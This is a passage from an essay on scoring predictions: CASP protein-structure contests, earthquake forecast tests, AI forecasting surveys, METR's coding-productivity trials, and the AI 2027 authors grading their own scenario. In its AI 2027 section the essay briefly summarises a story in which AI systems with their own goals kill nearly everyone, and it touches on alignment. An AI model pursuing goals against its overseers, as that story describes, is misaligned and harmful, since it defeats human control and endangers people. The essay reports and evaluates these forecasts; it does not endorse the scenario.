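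More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter of protest, noting that *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, had asked for the code but not received it. In an editorial, *Nature* replied that its policy allows exceptions, and that it wanted companies, which could easily choose not to publish, to submit their research to peer review. Days after the paper appeared, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024 and let academics apply for the model's weights for non-commercial use.

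DeepMind had also withheld AlphaFold 2's code for months, but independent assessors had already scored that system's predictions against unpublished structures. The evidence for AlphaFold 3 came from comparisons that its developers chose and ran themselves, although they took the reasonable precaution against contamination of testing it on structures released after its training data ended.

AlphaFold 3 was tested blind that summer, because outsiders could run CASP's 2024 targets through its public website. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 overall, and that a rival server slightly outscored it on single proteins and protein complexes. It did best on proteins bound to small molecules, where the organisers ran it as a control and it comfortably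 beat every team that entered. Its median error there was just over 1 ångström, about the accuracy the organisers think a chemist would want, so roughly half of its predictions were good enough to use. Most of these proteins were well-studied drug targets with related structures already in the public archive, and AlphaFold 3 would probably do worse on new ones.

The blind test supported some of the claims for AlphaFold 3, but the protesters still had a good case. A contest measures how well a system does on the contest's targets, but a drug researcher who wants to know whether it works on a particular molecule needs to run it.

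### The 2024 and 2026 rounds

The 2024 contest drew more than 128,000 predictions from 110 groups. Accuracy on single proteins barely changed, probably because it had reached the limit set by experimental error. Deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and both did badly unless a similar structure was already known. CASP notes that the RNA result contradicted claims that deep learning had solved the problem.

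The organisers have responded by seeking harder targets. The 2026 round concentrated on antibodies bound to their targets, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins with several shapes, and unusually large or poorly documented proteins. As a rule of thumb, CASP told laboratories that a structure is probably not worth submitting if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that even before this, the average CASP target was harder than a newly solved structure chosen at random. A low score in 2026 therefore doesn't mean a system does badly on ordinary proteins, and comparing 2026 scores directly with earlier ones would be misleading.

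CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups, 74 of them automatic servers. The organisers scheduled the results for release just before the conference opened in Rome on 30 November. That day, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, by 毛 and 杨 (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several first places. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of the resulting structures. It came first on single proteins and on immune complexes, and first among the servers on protein–nucleic acid complexes.

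The Tianjin centre supplied this information, and the report lists only first places. With so many categories, stages and subgroups, a strong team can choose which rankings to report, but a sceptical reader can look up the Tianjin team's other rankings.

### What the design needs

CASP pays almost nothing for its answers, because laboratories would have solved the structures anyway. They supplied 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, in return for little more than the chance to co-author a paper. Finding enough targets gets harder as the organisers' interests narrow. In fields where no answers are on the way, someone has to produce them or pay for them. For First Proof, mathematicians produced them by setting problems with sealed solutions. Two protein design contests, one run by the AI developer Anthropic and the Swiss company Adaptyv and the other based in Shanghai, each offer about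 5,000 free laboratory tests. 张 (2026), in *两场蛋白质大赛折射AI前沿竞争*, puts the usual price at several thousand yuan or more per protein. At that price, each contest's tests would cost well over ten million yuan.

A blind contest needs an agreed way to score predictions as much as it needs the answers. CASP lets its assessors add new measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's measures, so readers can see whether a result depends on the change. Protein scientists can do this because they broadly agree on what makes a prediction good, whereas AI developers and their critics have no comparable agreement on what makes a model safe.

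Rivals also have to be willing to take part. DeepMind had a lot to gain from winning in public, but entry is voluntary, and DeepMind did not compete in 2022. A company that expects to do badly can stay away. CASP has some leverage over teams that enter, since one that doesn't submit a short description of its method gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference. If a company stays away, outsiders can enter its system only if they have access to it, as they did with AlphaFold 3.

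The organisers also need money. In July 2025 the forum user boboviz (2025) reposted a report from the news site STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to CASP, enough to support it for about a year. Jumper and Baker also sit on CASP's scientific advisory board. It isn't ideal for a past winner to fund the contest, but anyone can recalculate the scores from the published predictions, so favouritism in the scoring would be hard to hide. It would be harder to spot in the choice of targets.

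CASP also works because it gets dozens of answers in a single summer. Earthquake scientists run similar tests through the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), but must wait much longer for results. Modellers divide a region into small cells and state in advance how many earthquakes of each size they expect in each cell over a fixed period. Independent test centres then compare these forecasts with the earthquakes that occur. CSEP grew out of an experiment in California that ran from 2006 to 2010. The region had 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above in that time, which was enough to separate some of the models, but large earthquakes are much rarer.

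Suppose one model gives a region a 2% chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake each year and another gives it 4%. The chance of five years without such an earthquake is 90% under the first model and 82% under the second, so five quiet years would favour the first by a factor of only 1.1. Even 50 quiet years would favour it by a factor of less than 3. An AI developer's claim that its model is very unlikely to cause a disaster is hard to test for the same reason, because a few years without a disaster would barely distinguish a safe model from a moderately dangerous one.

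CSEP's scientists get more data by scoring smaller earthquakes, which are far more common, and by testing models over larger regions. But a model that forecasts magnitude 5 earthquakes well may do less well at magnitude 7. For many forecasts, modellers hand their software to a test centre, which runs it. This prevents them from adjusting a model partway through a test that lasts years, and they don't have to make the code public.

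## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Several groups now collect forecasts about AI and score them once the outcomes are known. Forecasters wait longer for answers than CASP contestants do, but much less time than earthquake modellers, because many questions about AI are settled within a year. Forecasters don't need access to a developer's confidential information, and outsiders can compare the results with a company's own predictions.

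### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027. Participants forecast what the best scores on five benchmarks would be on 31 December 2025, along with OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who tell the pollster Gallup that advancing technology is the country's most important problem (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

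The organisers recruited mainly through X and their newsletter, and 421 people remained after filtering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the results, reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents were fairly junior and came from AI safety circles, so they do not represent AI experts as a whole.

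The last column of this table shows the rise the median participant expected divided by the actual rise. A value of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a value below 1 means the number rose faster than forecast.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches a strong engineer | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
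| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.4 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 9 |

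The FrontierMath forecast was very close to the actual result, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. Combining the two groups gave a forecast closer to the result than either group's median.

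Some forecasts missed partly because participants were given inaccurate starting values. The organisers told them that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The organisers' revenue figure relied on a number for OpenAI from August 2024, whereas Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Even from that starting value, the many participants who expected revenue to double or triple would have forecast far too little, because it grew about 4.8-fold.

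Grading required judgement too. The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the winning score covered only five of them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, midway through the forecast period. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the grading decisions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of his colleagues, who finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but it includes only staff who chose to share their names.

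Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the 906 valid ranges contained it. This is only limited evidence of good calibration, because the ranges concern just seven outcomes and the share varied by question, from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue.

Forecasters in the survey were about right on benchmarks, but this gives little support for the median participant's date for human-level AI, 2030. Participants who expected it by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which group has the right date. The AI Futures Project suggests that a naive reading of the benchmark results would put human-level AI on track for 2030.

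### Three probabilities

Participants gave probabilities for changes in OpenAI's risk ratings, so the Brier formula applies. OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in each area. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for model autonomy (the ability to act without human control) would rise to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk would rise to high. All three ratings rose. The organisers voided a fourth question, on persuasion, after OpenAI dropped that category.

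Brier score = [(0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²] / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 ≈ 0.26

The three forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but three questions are very weak evidence of forecasting skill. If the CBRN median had been 32% instead of 30%, the score would have been just below 0.25. Even if all three probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, all three ratings would have risen only about 12% of the time (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65).

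The score also depends on one contestable grading decision. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and the following month Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because the new system tracked that risk differently. The final results count it as a yes. Without that question, the score would be 0.14, a good result. The questions also asked what OpenAI would report, so the company under scrutiny supplied the answers.

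### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a contest with a longer horizon, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and others were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

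Both groups badly underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
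| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models drove all four failures, so anyone who missed it in 2022 was likely to miss on every row. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual figure was $7.50.

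Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. An executive who correctly predicts that a rising benchmark will keep rising has therefore shown very little skill. The institute found no relation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run catastrophe.

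Its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes with a given success rate. At the time, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which was most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year.

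Because artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hard to define, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote a detailed definition and asked its expert panel for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median forecast was 80%. The panel's judgment would settle the question, though a future panel may read the definition differently. Publishing the wording also lets readers catch mistakes. After the panel launched (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), a reader pointed out that the institute's report had presented some answers as probabilities when the question hadn't asked for any, and the institute changed the text.

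### How Metaculus keeps and scores forecasts

Metaculus, a public website where thousands of people forecast events, hosted the AI Digest question on CBRN risk. The page for *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) gives the exact wording, an opening date of 4 December 2024 and a closing date of 31 December 2025. It also shows a combined forecast of 40%, from only nine people. A public archive keeps the wording and dates fixed, but a question may still attract few forecasters.

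Metaculus timestamps every forecast. Its scores rest on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. On a yes-or-no question, the basic version, described in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, works out as:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability given to the actual outcome. Higher is better, unlike with the Brier score. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecast of 80% scores +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. The logarithm heavily penalizes overconfidence. A forecast that gives 90% to the wrong answer scores −232, and one that gives it 99.9% scores −897. The same two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81 and almost 1.

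A forecaster can change a forecast at any time, but each one counts for as long as it stood, so anyone who copies the obvious answer on the last day gains little. Suppose a question stays open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster who makes no forecast on day one, then forecasts 40% on day two, 70% on day three and 80% on day five, gets daily scores of 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

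When a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. Otherwise forecasters could exploit questions such as "Will this happen before 2030?", which can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until 2030. They could start near 100%, score highly whenever the event came early, and lower their forecast as the deadline approached if it didn't.

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its record on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that the community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. An earlier critic had called the site's AI forecasts "near chance", based on a smaller set of questions that gave a score of 0.237. Metaculus was right that the complete set is the fairer test, and it offered readers access to the data.

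The comparison with always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, is lenient because a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen can often do better. Metaculus also calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on these questions. Sixty-four outcomes are much better evidence than three, but luck can still affect the score a lot.

### A trial of AI coding tools

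Developers of AI tools often claim that their products make programmers faster. METR tested this claim in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from their own projects. The programmers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. Economists and machine-learning experts also forecast the overall effect before the results were known.

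| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the trial | −24% |
| Economists, before the result | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, before the result | −38% |
| Programmers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% |

Everyone who forecast the result of METR's trial expected AI to speed the programmers up, but the trial found a slowdown. Even afterwards, the programmers thought AI had saved them time, according to METR's paper, which Willison quoted on his weblog. The uncertainty range was 2% to 39% slower, so the trial is decent evidence of some slowdown but poor evidence of its exact size.

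AI tools soon improved, and METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks (range 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR called these figures unreliable because some programmers and tasks were missing from the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. METR thinks the true speedup was larger than it measured, but it can't say how much larger.

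An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. This is slight evidence that the programmers had some idea of where AI helped, even if they were poor at estimating how much.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents also forecast that the value gain would rise from 2 times in March 2026 to 2.5 times a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial. An AI developer that reports a productivity gain from an employee survey is relying on the kind of evidence that pointed in the wrong direction in that trial.

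### Self-graded records and anonymous scorecards

The announcement of the annual *State of AI Report* named only successful predictions, but the report's scorecard page gives the complete record. Its team has graded 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a 48% hit rate, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The team never edits the original wording, gives a reason for each verdict and admits that readers should be suspicious of the partial hits.

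Readers should be especially suspicious of the latest scores. Of the ten forecasts from 2025, the team graded two as hits, five as partial and three as misses. Counting each partial as half a hit raises the hit rate from 20% to 45%. Half credit matters less in the earlier years, when eight of 59 forecasts were partial.

Some of the wording also leaves the graders a lot of freedom. The State of AI Report forecast that challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in the chipmaker Nvidia's position, and graded this correct on the grounds that Nvidia remains dominant. That is true, but a critic could have argued for a different grade if a rival had gained a few points of market share. The forecasts also carry no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the 48% hit rate is impressive, as it would be for long shots, or poor, as it would be for safe bets. Even so, the team publishes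 its misses, so readers can dispute the grades, which most commentators don't allow.

Anonymous online scorecards look more independent, but the way they choose claims often determines the result. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 statements by 30 people and includes only misses, so it can't show anyone's hit rate. Forty-two of the 44 were too optimistic about AI, but that doesn't show that people habitually overestimate it. In the 2022 tournament, whose organisers chose the questions before knowing the answers, forecasters underestimated AI on all four of its AI outcomes. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) picks the "boldest" predictions each month. Bold predictions usually fail, so its score of 2.4 out of 10 for one month's batch was to be expected.

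The anonymously compiled AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions by three people and calculates hit rates from resolved predictions only. Successes therefore enter the record sooner than failures, a flaw that Metaculus's treatment of early resolutions prevents. For example, the index already lists as confirmed a forecast that annual AI investment would reach $1 trillion by about 2027, but if investment had fallen short, the forecast could not yet have been marked wrong.

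They were also generous in scoring a forecast that big technology companies would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. They confirmed it by adding up the revenue of three cloud businesses, which includes revenue from ordinary data storage and web hosting.

Small samples make these rankings even less meaningful. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives its own authors 100% based on one prediction and Elon Musk 0% based on three. Two of Musk's three predictions are nearly the same claim, that AI would outdo any single human by 2025. The scorecard also gives one executive 50% for a single partly correct prediction, but gives the critic Gary Marcus no score for two partly correct ones.

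Ignoring probabilities when grading forecasts is another common fault. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false someone's prediction of a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a famous open mathematics problem in 2025. The event didn't happen, but the forecast's Brier score is 0.36, which is better than the 1 that a 100% forecast would have received.

### Benchmarks and real-world effects

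Epoch AI interprets the AI Digest results as showing that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and much less reliable about real-world effects. If so, customers and regulators could learn little from good benchmark forecasts about the effects they most want to understand. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than it looks, because participants expected about 60% of the actual rise on Cybench and 40% of the actual rise in revenue, which are not wildly different errors. Benchmark scores also usually cannot exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, while revenue has no such limit.

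Other records don't show the same pattern. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters got benchmarks wrong, but they were forecasting up to three years ahead, against one year in the AI Digest survey, and that probably explains much of the difference. The *State of AI Report*'s record also points the other way, though its samples are small and its graders friendly. With half credit, its forecasts about industry, which include adoption and products, scored 75%, and its forecasts about research scored 63%.

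Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have also erred in both directions. Participants in METR's trial overestimated how much AI would help programmers, and AI Digest's participants underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate usefulness.

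The objection does hold in a narrower form, because a correct forecast of a benchmark score doesn't show how well the benchmark reflects real work. RE-Bench tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, which most real AI research lacks, so a correct forecast of the score leaves open how much research AI can take over. Forecasters also need to be scored on more questions about real-world outcomes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects predictions about the American economy from five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. Once the outcomes are known, these predictions should help show whether insiders forecast more accurately than everyone else.

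### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed their next survey on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The forecasts are for the end of the year, so the organisers can't give final scores yet.

Cotra published her forecasts in January. She expected the three companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $110 billion by December, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Her median forecast for METR's time horizon at 50% success, then just under five hours, was 24 hours. According to the AI Prophecy Index, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. Anyone who grades her at the end of the year will have to decide which time-horizon forecast to use. Metaculus would count both, each for as long as it stood.

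## AI 2027: a scenario graded by its authors

In April 2025, ten weeks after the AI Digest survey closed, two of its organisers and three co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a far more ambitious forecast in the form of a story. It describes how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards, with many dates and figures that readers can check. In February 2026 the team graded its own predictions for 2025.

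### The scenario and its numbers

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that help with its research. By early 2027 the agents are close to doing all of its coding, and each generation speeds up work on the next. By the end of the year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every mental task. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and its systems turn out to be safe.

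The authors thought most claims about the future were too vague, and hoped that concrete ones would let people "evaluate years later who was right". In AXRP's August 2026 interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives other people something definite to dispute. For example, the authors chose one specific goal for the story's AI, which he recalls giving only about a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

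AI 2027 is named for the year its authors considered the single most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing. It moved later before publication, and shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Since the authors thought events would probably come later than in the story, they should have expected reality to lag behind it, so a grade showing slower progress isn't necessarily a failure. The story's figures also have no probabilities attached, so they can't be given a Brier score.

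### The pace multiplier

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) doesn't sort the numerical predictions into hits and misses, which would treat a delay of one month like a delay of ten years. It gives each one a pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality is keeping step with the scenario, 0.5 if it is moving half as fast and 2 if it is moving twice as fast. For an event that has happened, the simplest version is:

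Pace = (scenario date − publication date) / (actual date − publication date)

The scenario had the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October 2025, six months after publication, according to FutureSearch (2025), which had analysed AI revenue for the scenario. Progress therefore ran at 2/6, or about 0.33, of the scenario's pace. The authors' figure was 0.44. Both are defensible because "June" and "October" each cover a month. Counting in days from 3 April, the pace ranges from 0.28 (1 June against 31 October) to 0.49 (30 June against 1 October).

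The multiplier is also very sensitive to delays in the early months. A four-month delay gives 0.33 for an event due two months after publication, but 24/28, or 0.86, for one due after two years. The valuation grade recovered quickly. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $1 trillion in April 2026, and PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) lists Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion on 13 July. By that measure the pace was a little under 0.8. Some private trades had already valued both companies slightly above $1 trillion, so a grader using those prices could have called the prediction almost exactly right.

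### The grades for 2025

The overall grade was about 65% of the predicted pace. The individual results varied widely.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Length of coding task AI can do with 80% success | A rising curve | A slower or similar curve | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
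| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI software research by AI | Noticeable gains during 2025 | Smaller gains, from a lower start | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by 2.5. The AI Digest survey participants also predicted too large a rise, though they were off by less. Both forecasts underestimated revenue, but AI 2027 came much closer.

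The size of the largest training run may be an exception to the computing grade. The authors' best guess, with "extremely wide uncertainty", was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Companies rarely disclose these figures, and even a dated, numerical prediction can be very hard to grade when only the developers know the number. As 2025 ended, the organiser of a prediction market on the scenario was asking traders for evidence about whether any public model had used 10²⁷ operations of training compute.

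### How the grader's choices move the total

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where the scenario did well. If each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The authors instead averaged within categories and then across them, which gave results between 58% and 66%. They argued that computing power is less central to tracking progress than what AI can do with it. That argument is reasonable, and it lowered their own grade, but they made it after they knew the outcomes.

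The choice matters because the authors use the grade to forecast. In the story, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence takes up the whole of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Where it comes from | Leap begins | Leap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category result | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | Headline grade | December 2027 | July 2029 |
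| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

So the same 15 outcomes can imply that superintelligence arrives in mid-2028 or at the start of 2030. AI Futures Project gives the same dates for its headline grade, then moves them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.

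Coding tasks have two grades because of a mistake in a graph. AI 2027 published a curve for METR's time horizon that didn't match its authors' own model. Progress ran at 0.66 of the predicted pace against the published curve, and at 1.04 against a corrected central curve from the model. To their credit, the authors report both numbers. But readers in April 2025 could see only the wrong curve, and forecasters have an easier test if they can replace a published prediction with the one they intended. I think 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public forecast, while 1.04 is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

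The lowest grade, 0.17, is for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. After METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, the authors decided that their uplift estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 during the year, and the authors now think it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Uplift then rose by 0.2 instead of 0.3, which is two-thirds of the predicted pace. But a grader who keeps the original starting point of 1.2 sees a rise of only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted pace. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project said that this "arguably" made the grade too harsh. That may be true, but the scenario also forecast the level of uplift, and that forecast was wrong.

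One measure moved at 0.17 times the scenario's pace and another at slightly above 1 times, which also casts doubt on using a single pace. A single multiplier assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. When money arrives early and research gains arrive late, an average doesn't describe the pace of either.

### Grading the vague passages

The authors judged most of the story's descriptive passages to be on pace, and some of these verdicts are easy to accept. AI 2027 described companies advertising AI "personal assistants" that could order a burrito, but few people using them. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to find users. The authors also recorded a clear miss. AI 2027 put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but the authors think the gap between the top American companies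 was at most about two months.

Other passages were nearly impossible to get wrong. The authors noted, for example, that the scenario's account of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Leaving such passages out of the tally would be fairer than counting them as on pace.

Readers of the February post questioned several other verdicts. The scenario said that companies would "frequently" update their models by late 2025. The authors counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent, but one reader had taken it to mean something like daily or weekly retraining and graded the prediction a B or B minus. Kokotajlo answered that the story doesn't reach that kind of continual learning until early 2027. He was probably right about what the text meant, but giving a number would have avoided the ambiguity.

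The verdict on biological weapons has a more serious weakness. In the scenario, AI offers substantial help to terrorists, and the authors called this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their models' biological risk ratings. But a reader pointed out that Anthropic had only said it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. A rating raised as a precaution is weak evidence that a model could give terrorists that help.

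Another reader asked how passages about Agent-1, OpenBrain's model in late 2025, could be mostly correct when no real model was close to it. By that reader's estimate from the authors' graph, Agent-1 could complete coding tasks of between 40 and 167 hours with 80% success. Even for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the figure was only about three hours. The descriptions fitted the real models of 2025, but those models were far less capable than Agent-1.

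The scenario's most frightening claims are about alignment, meaning whether an AI system really has the goals its developers intended. These claims are even harder to grade, while those about benchmarks and revenue can be graded precisely. A commenter on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

### Outside graders

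An independent tracker, which someone working on AI adoption in Hamburg maintains, follows 53 predictions from the scenario. After about a year it showed:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

In the maintainer's headline count, 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. That share rises to 61% without the nine untestable predictions, and to 87% if the 13 "emerging" ones are also left out. None of these figures is comparable with the authors' 65%, which measures speed rather than the share of predictions that came true.

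The tracker found that capabilities were mostly running late while risks were arriving early. In the scenario, an AI becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year earlier than in the scenario. An overall average would hide this difference between capabilities and risks. The tracker isn't fully independent, because the maintainer uses the authors' own grades as one reference point. The maintainer also chose which 53 sentences to treat as predictions.

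Other critics accept the grades but doubt their importance. One argued that uplift, which had the worst grade, matters most because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Lifland replied that nobody can observe uplift directly, so its grade is partly an educated guess. The critic also said that people who expect an explosion in AI capability and people who expect slower change make similar predictions until AI gets very powerful. If so, even perfect grades for 2025 would be little help in judging whether the events of 2027 will follow. Lifland thinks useful evidence will appear before AI gets that powerful but will take care to interpret. The critic's argument is stronger for the 2025 grades, since rising revenue and better coding tools fit both views.

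Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of its period. The scenario gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The revenue comparison is strong evidence for this ranking, because most other forecasts that Todd checked were also too low, and this one was bolder than most. But Todd's verdict on overall pace relies on the scenario authors' own grading, so it isn't an independent check.

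### The 2026 predictions

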